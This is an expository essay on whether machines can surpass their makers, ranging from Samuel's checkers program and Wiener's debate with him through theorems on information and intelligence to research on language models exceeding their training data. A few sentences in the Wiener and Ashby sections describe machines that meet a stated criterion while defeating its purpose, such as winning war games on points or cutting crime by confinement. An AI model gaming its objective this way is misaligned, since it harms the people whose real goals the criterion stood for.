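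At the end of each game, a separate part of the program decided which player had won or was ahead. If it was Alpha, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck where small changes no longer helped. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights, so that a single lucky win would not be enough.

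The program played extremely badly in its first seven games. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the twenty-eighth game people described it as better than average. It still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a corner.

A win over Samuel by the program would not have satisfied Ashby, because it could look as many as 20 moves ahead in some lines of play. The games between Alpha and Beta are closer to what he had in mind. Both players searched in the same way, so Alpha could improve on Beta only by judging positions better.

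Samuel's own knowledge still mattered a good deal. The program picked its features from a list of 38 that people drew up, and he found no satisfactory way for it to invent new ones. AlphaZero later needed no such list. Samuel's program played better than Samuel, who was no expert, but remained well below the best human players. In his second paper on it, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that it had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters.

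### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that Samuel's checkers program refuted the popular form of Lovelace's objection, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines really do overcome some of their designers' limitations, which can make them both effective and dangerous. The program could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play, and its opponents told Wiener that its tactics were original. He allowed that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had acted.

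Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Samuel's own results, because he did not know the right weights and so could not have put them into his program. But he was mainly concerned with intentions, and his experiments support him there, because a person chose what the program practised, even though its skill came from the practice. He had noted in 1959 that if someone reversed the sign of the part of the score that counted pieces, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would learn to do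 that better and better.

Wiener's claim about ability and Samuel's claim about intentions are therefore both true of the checkers program. Lovelace's objection seems stronger than it is when people confuse the two claims and conclude that because a machine's goal came from its maker, its skill must have come from there too.

Wiener feared that a machine, even one without a will of its own, would do what people had told it to do when they wanted something else. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realises that he should have stopped it. Samuel was never persuaded. In comments drafted for another mathematician, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as an "almost paranoid obsession". But Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had once thought beyond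 them, so the two men disagreed more about danger than about ability.

### A game between creator and creature

Wiener returned to the checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book on cybernetics and religion. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a kind of game against God for human souls. According to orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, God created the Devil. Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, can "play a significant game with his own creature".

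If the creator is all-powerful and knows everything, the result is never in doubt and the game is pointless. Wiener thought the contest in these stories could be real only if God was not omnipotent and might lose. A programmer is a limited creator. Wiener reported that Samuel's machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a long time, until Samuel took some instruction, practised, and began to win again.

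Wiener accepted that, in one sense, the designer had built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had explicitly foreseen all of his checkers program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. This is a good argument against complete foresight. Samuel's recovery does not weaken it, because he had to study and practise to get better at checkers, which he would not have needed to do if he had already known how his program would play.

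### Where there is no test

All of these machines need a test of success that the maker can apply or build into the machine. Wiener thought that learning machines could take on any task with a "clear-cut, objective criterion of merit". Checkers has one, because even a child can tell who has won, but the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* doesn't. Its balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves, its mallets are flamingos, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules, so a player has nothing to learn.

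Ashby hoped to use his amplifier on social problems. He imagined asking a machine to find a way of organising society that would keep unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week, and every family's income above £500 a year. Anyone with the statistics could check whether a society met these conditions. But the Homeostat could try a new combination quickly, whereas a country might need years to try a new economic policy, and a bad policy would do harm in the meantime. The conditions also leave out most of what people care about. A government might meet the crime condition by locking everyone in their homes, and the machine would not search for anything better.

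Ashby proposed to save time by searching in a model instead of the real world. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to look for Neptune with pencil and paper, when searching the sky by telescope might have taken a lifetime. But they had an accurate theory of gravity, and astronomers could check the answer by looking. Wiener's example of a machine that controls nuclear weapons has neither advantage. Its makers could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring of those games does not match what the country wants, the machine may learn to win on points even if the country would not survive.

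A designer can sometimes test a machine's work without being able to do the task themselves. People can often check a proof line by line even if they could never have found it, and a computer can do the checking for them. Engineers can measure how much fuel an engine burns even if they could not have designed it. In fields like these, a designer can recognise work that is better than their own and keep whatever produced it.

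A machine that surpasses people in nearly every field would also have to do well in fields where the only test is expert opinion. Historians could reward it for convincing explanations of the French Revolution, but they might mark down one that was too good for them to appreciate. They could test the machine more fairly by asking it to predict what an unopened archive contains and then checking.

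## Can a made thing contain more than its maker put in?

Samuel's checkers program beat him, which is an apparent counterexample to the creator-limit principle. A defender can reply that the program was only faster than Samuel, or that he had indirectly supplied its skill. Several logicians and mathematicians have offered arguments that would support this reply with theorems. If one of these arguments is sound, the principle holds despite the apparent counterexample.

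### Gödel's remark about creators

In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, the logician Kurt Gödel said that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", because they can have only the properties he gave them. Out of context, this sounds like an argument that no machine could find out anything its maker did not know.

Gödel was discussing mathematics. His incompleteness theorems show that if a computer can list the axioms of a consistent theory of arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted in that theory. The mathematician Roman Kossak traces another claim, now known as Gödel's disjunction, to the Gibbs lecture. It states that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Gödel made the remark about creators while discussing the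 second possibility. He argued that if people had invented the numbers, they would know everything about them. A problem about numbers that people could never solve would therefore suggest that numbers exist independently of us.

He anticipated the objection that people build machines without being able to predict everything the machines will do. He thought this a poor objection because people build machines from existing materials, which have properties of their own. If mathematicians also worked with given material, then something in mathematics would exist independently of them, which was the conclusion he wanted.

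This answer saves his argument about numbers, but only by making machines an exception to the remark. A programmer also works with given material. She did not invent arithmetic or decide which checkers positions are winning, even if she wrote every line of the program that finds them.

### Alexander's theorem

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) uses a theorem about idealised machines to cast doubt on whether one machine could design a more intelligent one. He quotes Gödel's remark in a footnote as anticipating this argument.

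Alexander's measure of intelligence relies on ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal larger than all the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and, much later, ω·2 and ω². Alexander represents these numbers with computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that runs forever and prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω. In general, a program that prints only programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals those programs stand for.

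Getting from ω to ω+1 is easy, since you only have to write a program that prints the program for ω. To reach ω·2, you have to notice the pattern and write a program that prints the programs for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Alexander conjectures that each jump of this sort takes more intelligence than the jumps before it. He imagines an agent that sits in an empty room forever, listing everything it knows. He defines the agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals whose programs it knows to be of the right kind.

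One agent *totally endorses* another if it knows that the other is truthful and knows the other's code, meaning it has programs that list what the other knows. Suppose a maker totally endorses her machine.

1. From the machine's code, she writes a program P that prints every program the machine knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. She knows that the machine is truthful, so she knows that all these programs do stand for ordinals.
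3. She knows the general rule that a program printing only such programs stands for an ordinal itself. So she knows that P does.
4. P's ordinal is larger than every ordinal the machine has a known program for, so the maker ranks above the machine.

For example, if the machine knows programs for all the finite numbers and nothing higher, it ranks at ω. P then stands for ω, and because the maker knows this, she ranks at ω+1 or above.

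Alexander argues that a machine designing another would normally know the new machine's code and would want to make sure that the new machine believed no mathematical falsehoods. If it succeeded in both, each machine in Good's sequence would rank below its designer on Alexander's measure. Alexander also proves, without relying on that measure, that no infinite series of agents can exist in which each totally endorses the next, because ordinals cannot go on decreasing forever. Someone counting down from ω must first drop to a finite number, perhaps a million, and then has at most a million steps left. But Good did not need an infinite series, since a few dozen generations might be enough to leave people far behind.

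### What the theorem assumes

Alexander's agents have unlimited time and know everything that follows from what they know. If such an agent knew the rules of chess, it would also know the best move in every position, so it could learn nothing from a chess program. Deep Blue could outplay its programmers because they knew the rules but could not work out everything that followed from them. The idealisation therefore rules out the most familiar way for a machine to surpass its maker.

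Alexander considers whether a machine could learn from the world after its designer has finished with it. He replies that at any moment it will have made only finitely many observations, and we could tell the designer what they were before comparing the two. This comparison is too generous to the designer. If a machine has learned chemistry from a library, it knows more chemistry than its designer does, even if she would know as much given the same books and unlimited time to read them.

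His measure can also rise for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In one of his examples, an agent knows that a certain very large ordinal exists because it trusts the mathematics professor who said so. The maker in the proof gains her advantage in much the same way, by trusting everything the machine knows and going one step further. A student can name a number larger than any in her textbook by adding one to the largest, but this does not make her a better mathematician than the textbook's author. Alexander accepts that no single measure captures intelligence and compares his own to IQ in this respect.

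The condition about truthfulness matters most, because the theorem also works in reverse. If a truthful machine ranks at least as high as its maker, the maker cannot totally endorse it. She may still have built it, but she cannot both have its full code and know for certain that everything it believes is true.

Copying is the simplest example. William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that an idealised mechanical agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. An agent that printed an exact copy of itself therefore could not fully endorse the copy, even though the two would be equally intelligent. If the agent also gave the copy a randomly chosen claim that some particular program stands for an ordinal, and the claim happened to be true and the ordinal large enough, the copy would outrank its maker on Alexander's scale. The maker could not be sure that this had happened.

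Engineers usually test a machine, find that it does well, and use it without a proof that it is always right. Ashby's chess machine, which kept whatever rules won, would give its designer plenty of evidence that the rules were good but no guarantee.

Alexander points out an exception for machines with more than one designer. If two designers each write half the code of a third machine and keep their halves secret from each other, neither knows the whole code. The theorem then does not apply, and the new machine could be more intelligent than either designer. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that organisms cannot continue forever by asexual reproduction alone. In practice, secrecy is hardly necessary, because nobody who works on a large software project has read all of the code or worked out everything it implies.

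### Machines of a higher class

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objects to Good's sequence for a different reason. In an interview transcript published by Mind Matters, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he calls the sequence mathematically impossible because "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level".

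His levels are classes of computing machine. All ordinary computers belong to one class because they can all run the same programs, given enough time and memory. Mathematicians have also defined imaginary machines of higher classes, including one that could solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can. An ordinary computer cannot write a program that solves it, because the computer could then run that program and solve the problem itself.

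Bringsjord concludes that a series of machines designing machines could gain only speed, which he does not regard as intelligence. He says that we do not know how long Aristotle took to work out his logic, and that we would not think less of him if it had taken a month.

Chalmers had already answered a version of this argument in a reply to his critics. If human brains can do only what ordinary computers can do, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to the same class, despite the enormous differences between them. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of that class. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than we are without belonging to a higher class.

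The differences within a class go beyond speed. A program that picks legal chess moves at random will play just as badly on a computer a million times faster. To play better, it needs a different method, and an ordinary computer can search for one.

Bringsjord also believes that people belong to a higher class than computers, because mathematicians can reason about infinite structures that no algorithm could contain. He counts Gödel as an ally. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg confirms that Gödel made the mind's superiority over any finite machine a central claim of his Gibbs lecture, and was still trying to argue for it in 1972. But Gödel's theorems support only the claim that either the mind surpasses any finite machine or there are problems people will never be able to solve. Someone who accepts the second possibility can still regard the mind as a machine.

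Even if people belong to a higher class, Chalmers sees no reason why machines could not belong to it too. Engineers might build a machine that uses the same natural process that gives the brain its extra power. An ordinary computer might even build one. The theorem covers what a computer can achieve by processing digital information, but a computer that controls laboratory equipment could direct the assembly of a device that works on other principles.

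Some of Bringsjord's examples are also out of date. He said in the interview that no machine could immediately turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story, unless it plagiarised one. Ordinary computers now do this routinely, without having moved to a higher class.

### Counting the information in a program

A result about Kolmogorov complexity comes closer to a law that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone put it in. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K as in Legg and Hutter's formula, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros contain very little of this *algorithmic information*, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

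Suppose a program *p* receives an input *d* and prints an output *x*. Then:

K(x) ≤ length of p + length of d + c

Here *c* is the length of a general instruction to run a given program on a given input, and it is the same for every *p* and *d*. The inequality holds because the program, the input and that instruction together form a program that prints *x*, so the shortest program that prints *x* cannot be longer. However long the computer runs, its output will have hardly any more algorithmic information than the program and input it started with.

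A program's output can contain more algorithmic information than its programmer supplied, because the input counts too. A machine with a camera can take in more of it in an afternoon than its programmers could type in their lifetimes. A random source also adds information, but none about chess, as two engineers told Ashby at the Macy conference.

A machine also doesn't need much algorithmic information to be good at something. The million coin tosses contain more of it than many strong chess programs but are useless. The creator-limit principle would follow from the inequality only if greater intelligence always required more algorithmic information than the maker had. Nobody has shown that, and the maker's brain presumably contains far more than the few pages of code she writes. A machine could contain much less than her brain does and still outperform her.

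### Dembski's conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician known for defending intelligent design, measures information in a way that ties it more closely to success. Mind Matters (2025) describes his example of someone hunting for an Easter egg while a guide calls out "warmer" or "colder". The clues make the egg easier to find, but Dembski asks where the guide got the information. In *The Conservation of Information* he presents a theorem that finding a successful search takes at least as much information as completing the original search.

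Suppose an egg is hidden in one of 1,024 places and a hunter has one guess. The chance of success is 1 in 1,024, which corresponds to ten bits of information. If a guide divides the places into 32 groups of 32 and names the right group, the hunter's chance rises to 1 in 32, which leaves five bits to find. But a guide could name any of the 32 groups, so someone who picked a guide blindly would have a 1 in 32 chance of picking one who names the right group. Finding a useful guide therefore takes five bits of information, the same amount that the guide provides.

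Dembski's *Nature's Missing Law of Information* introduces a 2025 monograph that treats the claim in its subtitle, "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information", as a general law. His colleague Robert Marks draws a similar conclusion about computers in Mind Matters' *Sorry, AI can’t do our thinking for us*. Marks says that a program could write a better program only by being creative, and that any creativity it showed would belong to the programmer who put it there.

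Even if Dembski's accounting is right, Marks's conclusion does not follow. The information must come from somewhere, but not necessarily from the programmer. A child with a metal detector can find an egg wrapped in foil even though the person who built the detector had no idea where the egg was. The information comes from the egg. Similarly, Samuel's program got its weights from the game of checkers, not from Samuel, who did not know them.

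Dembski could answer that the choice of a metal detector over all the useless instruments also contained information. That is true, but people can know that eggs often come in foil without knowing where any particular egg is. Such general knowledge can help a maker build a machine that finds things she could not find herself.

In his essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, Dembski accepts that machines can outperform their makers, and that a chess program on a phone can beat the strongest grandmaster. But he asks whether a creation can exceed its creator "in its very order of being", and says that Blaise Pascal's calculating machine did not exceed Pascal in this sense, even if it was better at some arithmetic. This way of ranking things is close to the one behind Descartes's causal adequacy principle. It concerns what kind of thing a machine is, and a machine could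 rank below us on it while doing better physics than we do.

Dembski's essay also argues that neural networks cannot output anything fundamentally new because all their output combines a fixed, finite number of basic elements. But every novel in English combines 26 letters and some punctuation, and every statue fits into three dimensions. Novelists and sculptors still make new things, so having a finite number of basic elements cannot be what stops a machine from doing the same.

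### Perfect play from a short program

People know exactly what the maker put into a chess endgame tablebase. It lists every possible position with a small number of pieces and the result of each if both sides play perfectly. To build one, a programmer needs only the rules of chess and a procedure that works backwards from the end of the game.

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, including whose turn it is.
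2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if the player to move has a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
4. Mark a position as lost if every available move leaves the opponent in a won position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

If the program also records the round in which it marked each position, the table will show how many moves a win takes. A competent programmer can write a basic version in a few hundred lines without being good at chess or including anything about strategy.

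The results have surprised experts. For more than a century, chess books taught that a knight could hold out against two bishops if the defender reached a certain position. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson's tables showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. A few years earlier, the American grandmaster Walter Browne had bet that he could beat one of Thompson's programs with a queen against a rook, an ending that textbooks described as a straightforward win. He failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again and succeeded on the fiftieth move.

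Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, for a total of more than 400 trillion positions. In one of them, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. Strong players can make no sense of most of such a sequence, and no person could play it unaided. Yet by the inequality above, the table has little more algorithmic information than the short program that generates it.

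Tablebases would not impress Bringsjord, because he excludes chess on the grounds that a fixed algorithm can solve it. They are also very narrow. They cannot play the opening, and the same method could not cover the whole game because no computer could store that many positions. But the creator-limit principle is supposed to hold for everything people make. If a few hundred lines of code by a mediocre player can produce play that no grandmaster can match, the amount of information in those lines cannot set the limit.

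The rules logically contained the table, as a defender can still point out, but Browne had the same rules, and knowing them was not enough to show him how to beat the rook. He had not worked out their consequences, and neither Kolmogorov complexity nor Alexander's ranking accounts for that work.

### What a limited reasoner can learn

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information by which a made thing can contain more than its maker put in. The paper starts from several puzzles, including one about AlphaZero. The rules of AlphaZero's games and the way it taught itself are both easy to describe. By the usual measures, the large trained network therefore contains almost no information beyond those short descriptions, although it plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues think these measures go wrong here because they assume an observer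 with unlimited computing power.

Their alternative, *epiplexity*, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data. The observer looks for the shortest complete description of the data, made up of a model that captures the patterns and a record of whatever the model fails to predict. The model must run within a time limit. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description, and *time-bounded entropy* is the amount in the record.

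Conway's Game of Life, one of the paper's examples, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns emerge that move across the grid like objects and affect one another when they meet. Suppose an observer sees many starting grids and has to predict what each will look like much later.

| Model | Bits in the model | Bits left unpredicted | Total | Fast enough? |
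|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Catalogue of moving objects and their collisions | 20,000 | 300,000 | 320,000 | Yes |
| The exact rules, applied step by step | 500 | 0 | 500 | No |

An observer with unlimited time would use the exact rules and learn only 500 bits. An observer with limited time cannot run the rules for long enough, so the best model available is the catalogue, which contains 20,000 bits of structure, 40 times as much as the rules that generated the data. In this sense, a learner can get more out of a process than its designer wrote into it, without breaking the law about algorithmic information.

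The measure also separates structure from unpredictability. A good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string of digits that nobody without the key can distinguish from coin tosses in a reasonable time. For an observer with limited computing time, the string has a lot of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn. Long computation therefore does not always create structure.

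To estimate epiplexity in practice, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and track its prediction error. If the error starts high and falls gradually to a much lower level, the network has absorbed a lot of structure. If the error barely changes, the data were either simple or mostly noise. They roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between the error curve and its final level.

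How much there is to learn depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, uses the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices may have to discover how forced sales spread from one investor to another. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity can collapse. But a programmer who has the code and lacks the time to work out its consequences can still learn from its output, like Browne, who knew the rules of chess.

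Epiplexity does not measure intelligence. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a great deal of structure that doesn't help with a particular task. They also compare what a model learns with the process that generated its data, not with everything the programmer knows. But their work does show that the theorems about conserved information don't prove the creator-limit principle, because those theorems ignore the limits on computation that both people and machines face. By running the computation, a maker can end up with a machine that contains knowledge she never had and nobody put there.

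## Can a learner exceed the examples it was given?

AlphaZero learned chess from its own games. Language models, the neural networks that people now use to write, translate and code, instead learn by predicting text, mostly text that people wrote. A defender of the exemplar premise can now argue that training should bring a model up to the human level but no further, because no text by a greater-than-human mind exists for it to learn from.

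This argument requires only that a learner cannot exceed its examples, not that people cannot conceive of a greater mind. But "the human level" could mean the level of the average author, the best author or all authors together, and a model might exceed one of these without exceeding the others.

### Predicting people and imitating them

Given part of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this task can require more than human intelligence, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it.

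One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a line by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A model that has read only "8,633" must factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes have hundreds of digits, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the product is enormously hard. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage that, but training would reward one that did. Similarly, a model that predicts the results section of a scientific paper has to work out how the experiment would turn out, while the scientist who wrote the paper recorded what happened.

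Mistakes also show the difference between predicting and imitating. Suppose a child always forgets to carry and writes 27 + 15 = 32. A teacher who can predict that answer knows more arithmetic than the child. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing someone else, who correctly guesses that person's errors without being equally prone to them.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about how much this proves. One objected that Yudkowsky compares perfect prediction with ordinary human performance, although people could also do better at most human tasks. Another replied that the argument requires only that training keep rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. That is enough to refute the claim that human text by itself sets a limit, but it does not show how far past the human level a real model will get.

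The objector can also argue that a perfect predictor would continue a mediocre mathematician's paper with mediocre mathematics. It would use its extra ability to predict what the mathematician would write. Getting better work from such a model takes a further step.

### Majority votes

The simplest next step is to have the model give the most common answer. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Larger panels do better.

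| Experts | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% |

Both assumptions matter. If each expert is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than one expert alone. If everyone shares a misconception on one question in ten, the majority cannot be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

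Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a language model can produce the effect of this kind of vote without anyone tallying the answers. They say a model *transcends* its sources if its average test score is higher than that of the best expert who produced its training data. They proved that, in their setting, a model that perfectly imitates the mixture of experts cannot transcend them, because its score is the average of theirs and so cannot exceed the highest.

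The result changes if the model favours its most probable answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it does so. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 40 per cent of players in a chess position find the best move and the rest split evenly among eight different mistakes. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, as the players did. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 78 per cent, and at 0.25 to about 99 per cent.

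To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on human games from the chess website Lichess. The models saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. One learned from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a 1500 player should score roughly 95 per cent against a 1000 player.

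The third model did not surpass its players. The researchers' explanation is that stronger players make less varied mistakes, and their data showed less variety in the stronger players' moves. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. Stronger players more often lack the same skills, and a vote among them cannot supply those skills.

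Lichess gives new players a starting rating of 1500, so none of these models played especially well. The researchers warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Their result shows that an imitator can beat the people it imitates, but it does not show how to build a mind that surpasses everyone.

### Knowledge from many people

Voting is only one way for a learner to exceed its individual sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways and tests each by training models on text from simulated experts who know parts of a large body of invented facts.

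- *Denoising* is the cancelling of independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. A majority of experts was wrong on most questions, but the wrong answers were scattered, so the right one was usually the most common.
- *Selection* is learning each subject from the people who know it. Experts who each knew only 1 per cent of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This can work even when everyone else shares a misconception.
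- *Generalization* is combining facts that no single expert had. If one person knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born, neither can name the birthplace of the company's founder, but a model trained on both may be able to.

Questions that required generalization were the hardest. The model answered 34 per cent of them correctly, while a simple guessing rule would have scored 20 per cent. It scored over 60 per cent when it wrote down the intermediate step, the founder's name, before answering.

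A model that relies on denoising or selection can contain more knowledge than any one person has without containing anything new to humanity. Generalization can produce conclusions that nobody has drawn, and libraries contain a vast number of facts that nobody has put together. All three still start from human text, and Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of entirely new skills from their scheme.

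### Learning without human games

The clearest case of such discovery comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict moves from human games. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random moves and improved by repeating the following steps.

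1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. Before each move, the program uses those estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.

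The improved network then guides the next search. The search makes the program play better than the network could alone, so the network always has stronger play to learn from. AlphaGo Zero thus produced its own better examples, which a learner must get from elsewhere according to the human-data argument. Like Ashby's chess machine, it relied on the rules of the game to determine what worked.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals in 60 straight online games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This gave it a head start and made it better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but it also limited how well it played, and AlphaGo Zero was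 beating it within a day.

AlphaZero applied the method to three games. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess) after two. In Go, it passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after 30 hours. These times are short because DeepMind used thousands of specialised processors. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

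AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without being given any examples of superhuman play, so the exemplar premise is false for Go. A defender of the premise can reply that most intellectual work, unlike Go, has no definite winner.

### Rewards for correct answers

Mathematics and programming fall between Go and ordinary writing. A computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run a program to see whether it works. Developers therefore train a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, on problems with checkable answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

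In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt scores +0.75, which makes the model more likely to write something similar, and each incorrect one scores −0.25, which makes it less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

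Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives a model new abilities. They compared models before and after training by counting the problems that each solved at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

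A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts therefore has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

| Problems solved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| In 256 attempts | 69.1% | 63.9% |

These figures are for a model with seven billion adjustable settings, on mathematics problems it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American school competition, a similar base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained counterpart solved 19, all among those 23. Models trained instead on solutions written by a stronger model did extend their range.

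Yue and colleagues think language is harder than Go because it offers so many more possible moves. Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so a language model has to start from what it learned from people, and it tends to stay close to that.

The experiment measured a limit set by the base model, and nobody has shown that this limit lies at the human level. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the exemplar premise than it looks, even though only the models with a stronger teacher went further. A base model's rare successes might include a proof that no person has found. A checker could pick it out, and reinforcement learning could make such proofs more common, even if it only strengthened what the base model could already produce. And if new reasoning had to come from a stronger teacher, the strongest model at any given time could not have acquired its own, because it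 had no stronger model to learn from.

### The replies

Later work disputes how to interpret the loss of range. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) attributes it to how training shifts probability between problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Training raises A to 90 per cent and lets B fall to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96 to 50 per cent. The model has lost a rare ability because training did not maintain it, and a different training schedule might have prevented the loss.

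Another approach is to look at which parts of a solution training changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models differed. This changed only about 4 per cent of tokens but recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent. So the base model could already write nearly all of a good solution. But making it favour its own most probable continuations did not help on these problems, so it would not reliably have made the few important choices alone.

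Training can also teach models to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but never saw one applied to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning taught them to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the skill carried over to new settings. In Qu's own experiments, small models that had mastered every part could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, because there was nothing to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the parts was enough for them to start improving.

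A still more controlled experiment comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch on nine million puzzle games by a scripted player, so they knew exactly how good the examples were. In one puzzle a key usually opens a chest, but jams one time in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then only a hammer works. If 5 per cent of locks have changed, the chance that this one has, after two failures with the key, is:

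0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57%

At that point, switching to the hammer is always better, but the scripted player switched only 57 per cent of the time. The base models copied it closely, leaning towards the hammer 56 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77 per cent. On new problems, it closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible play. Since the base models matched the scripted player so closely, the trained models outperformed the player they learned from.

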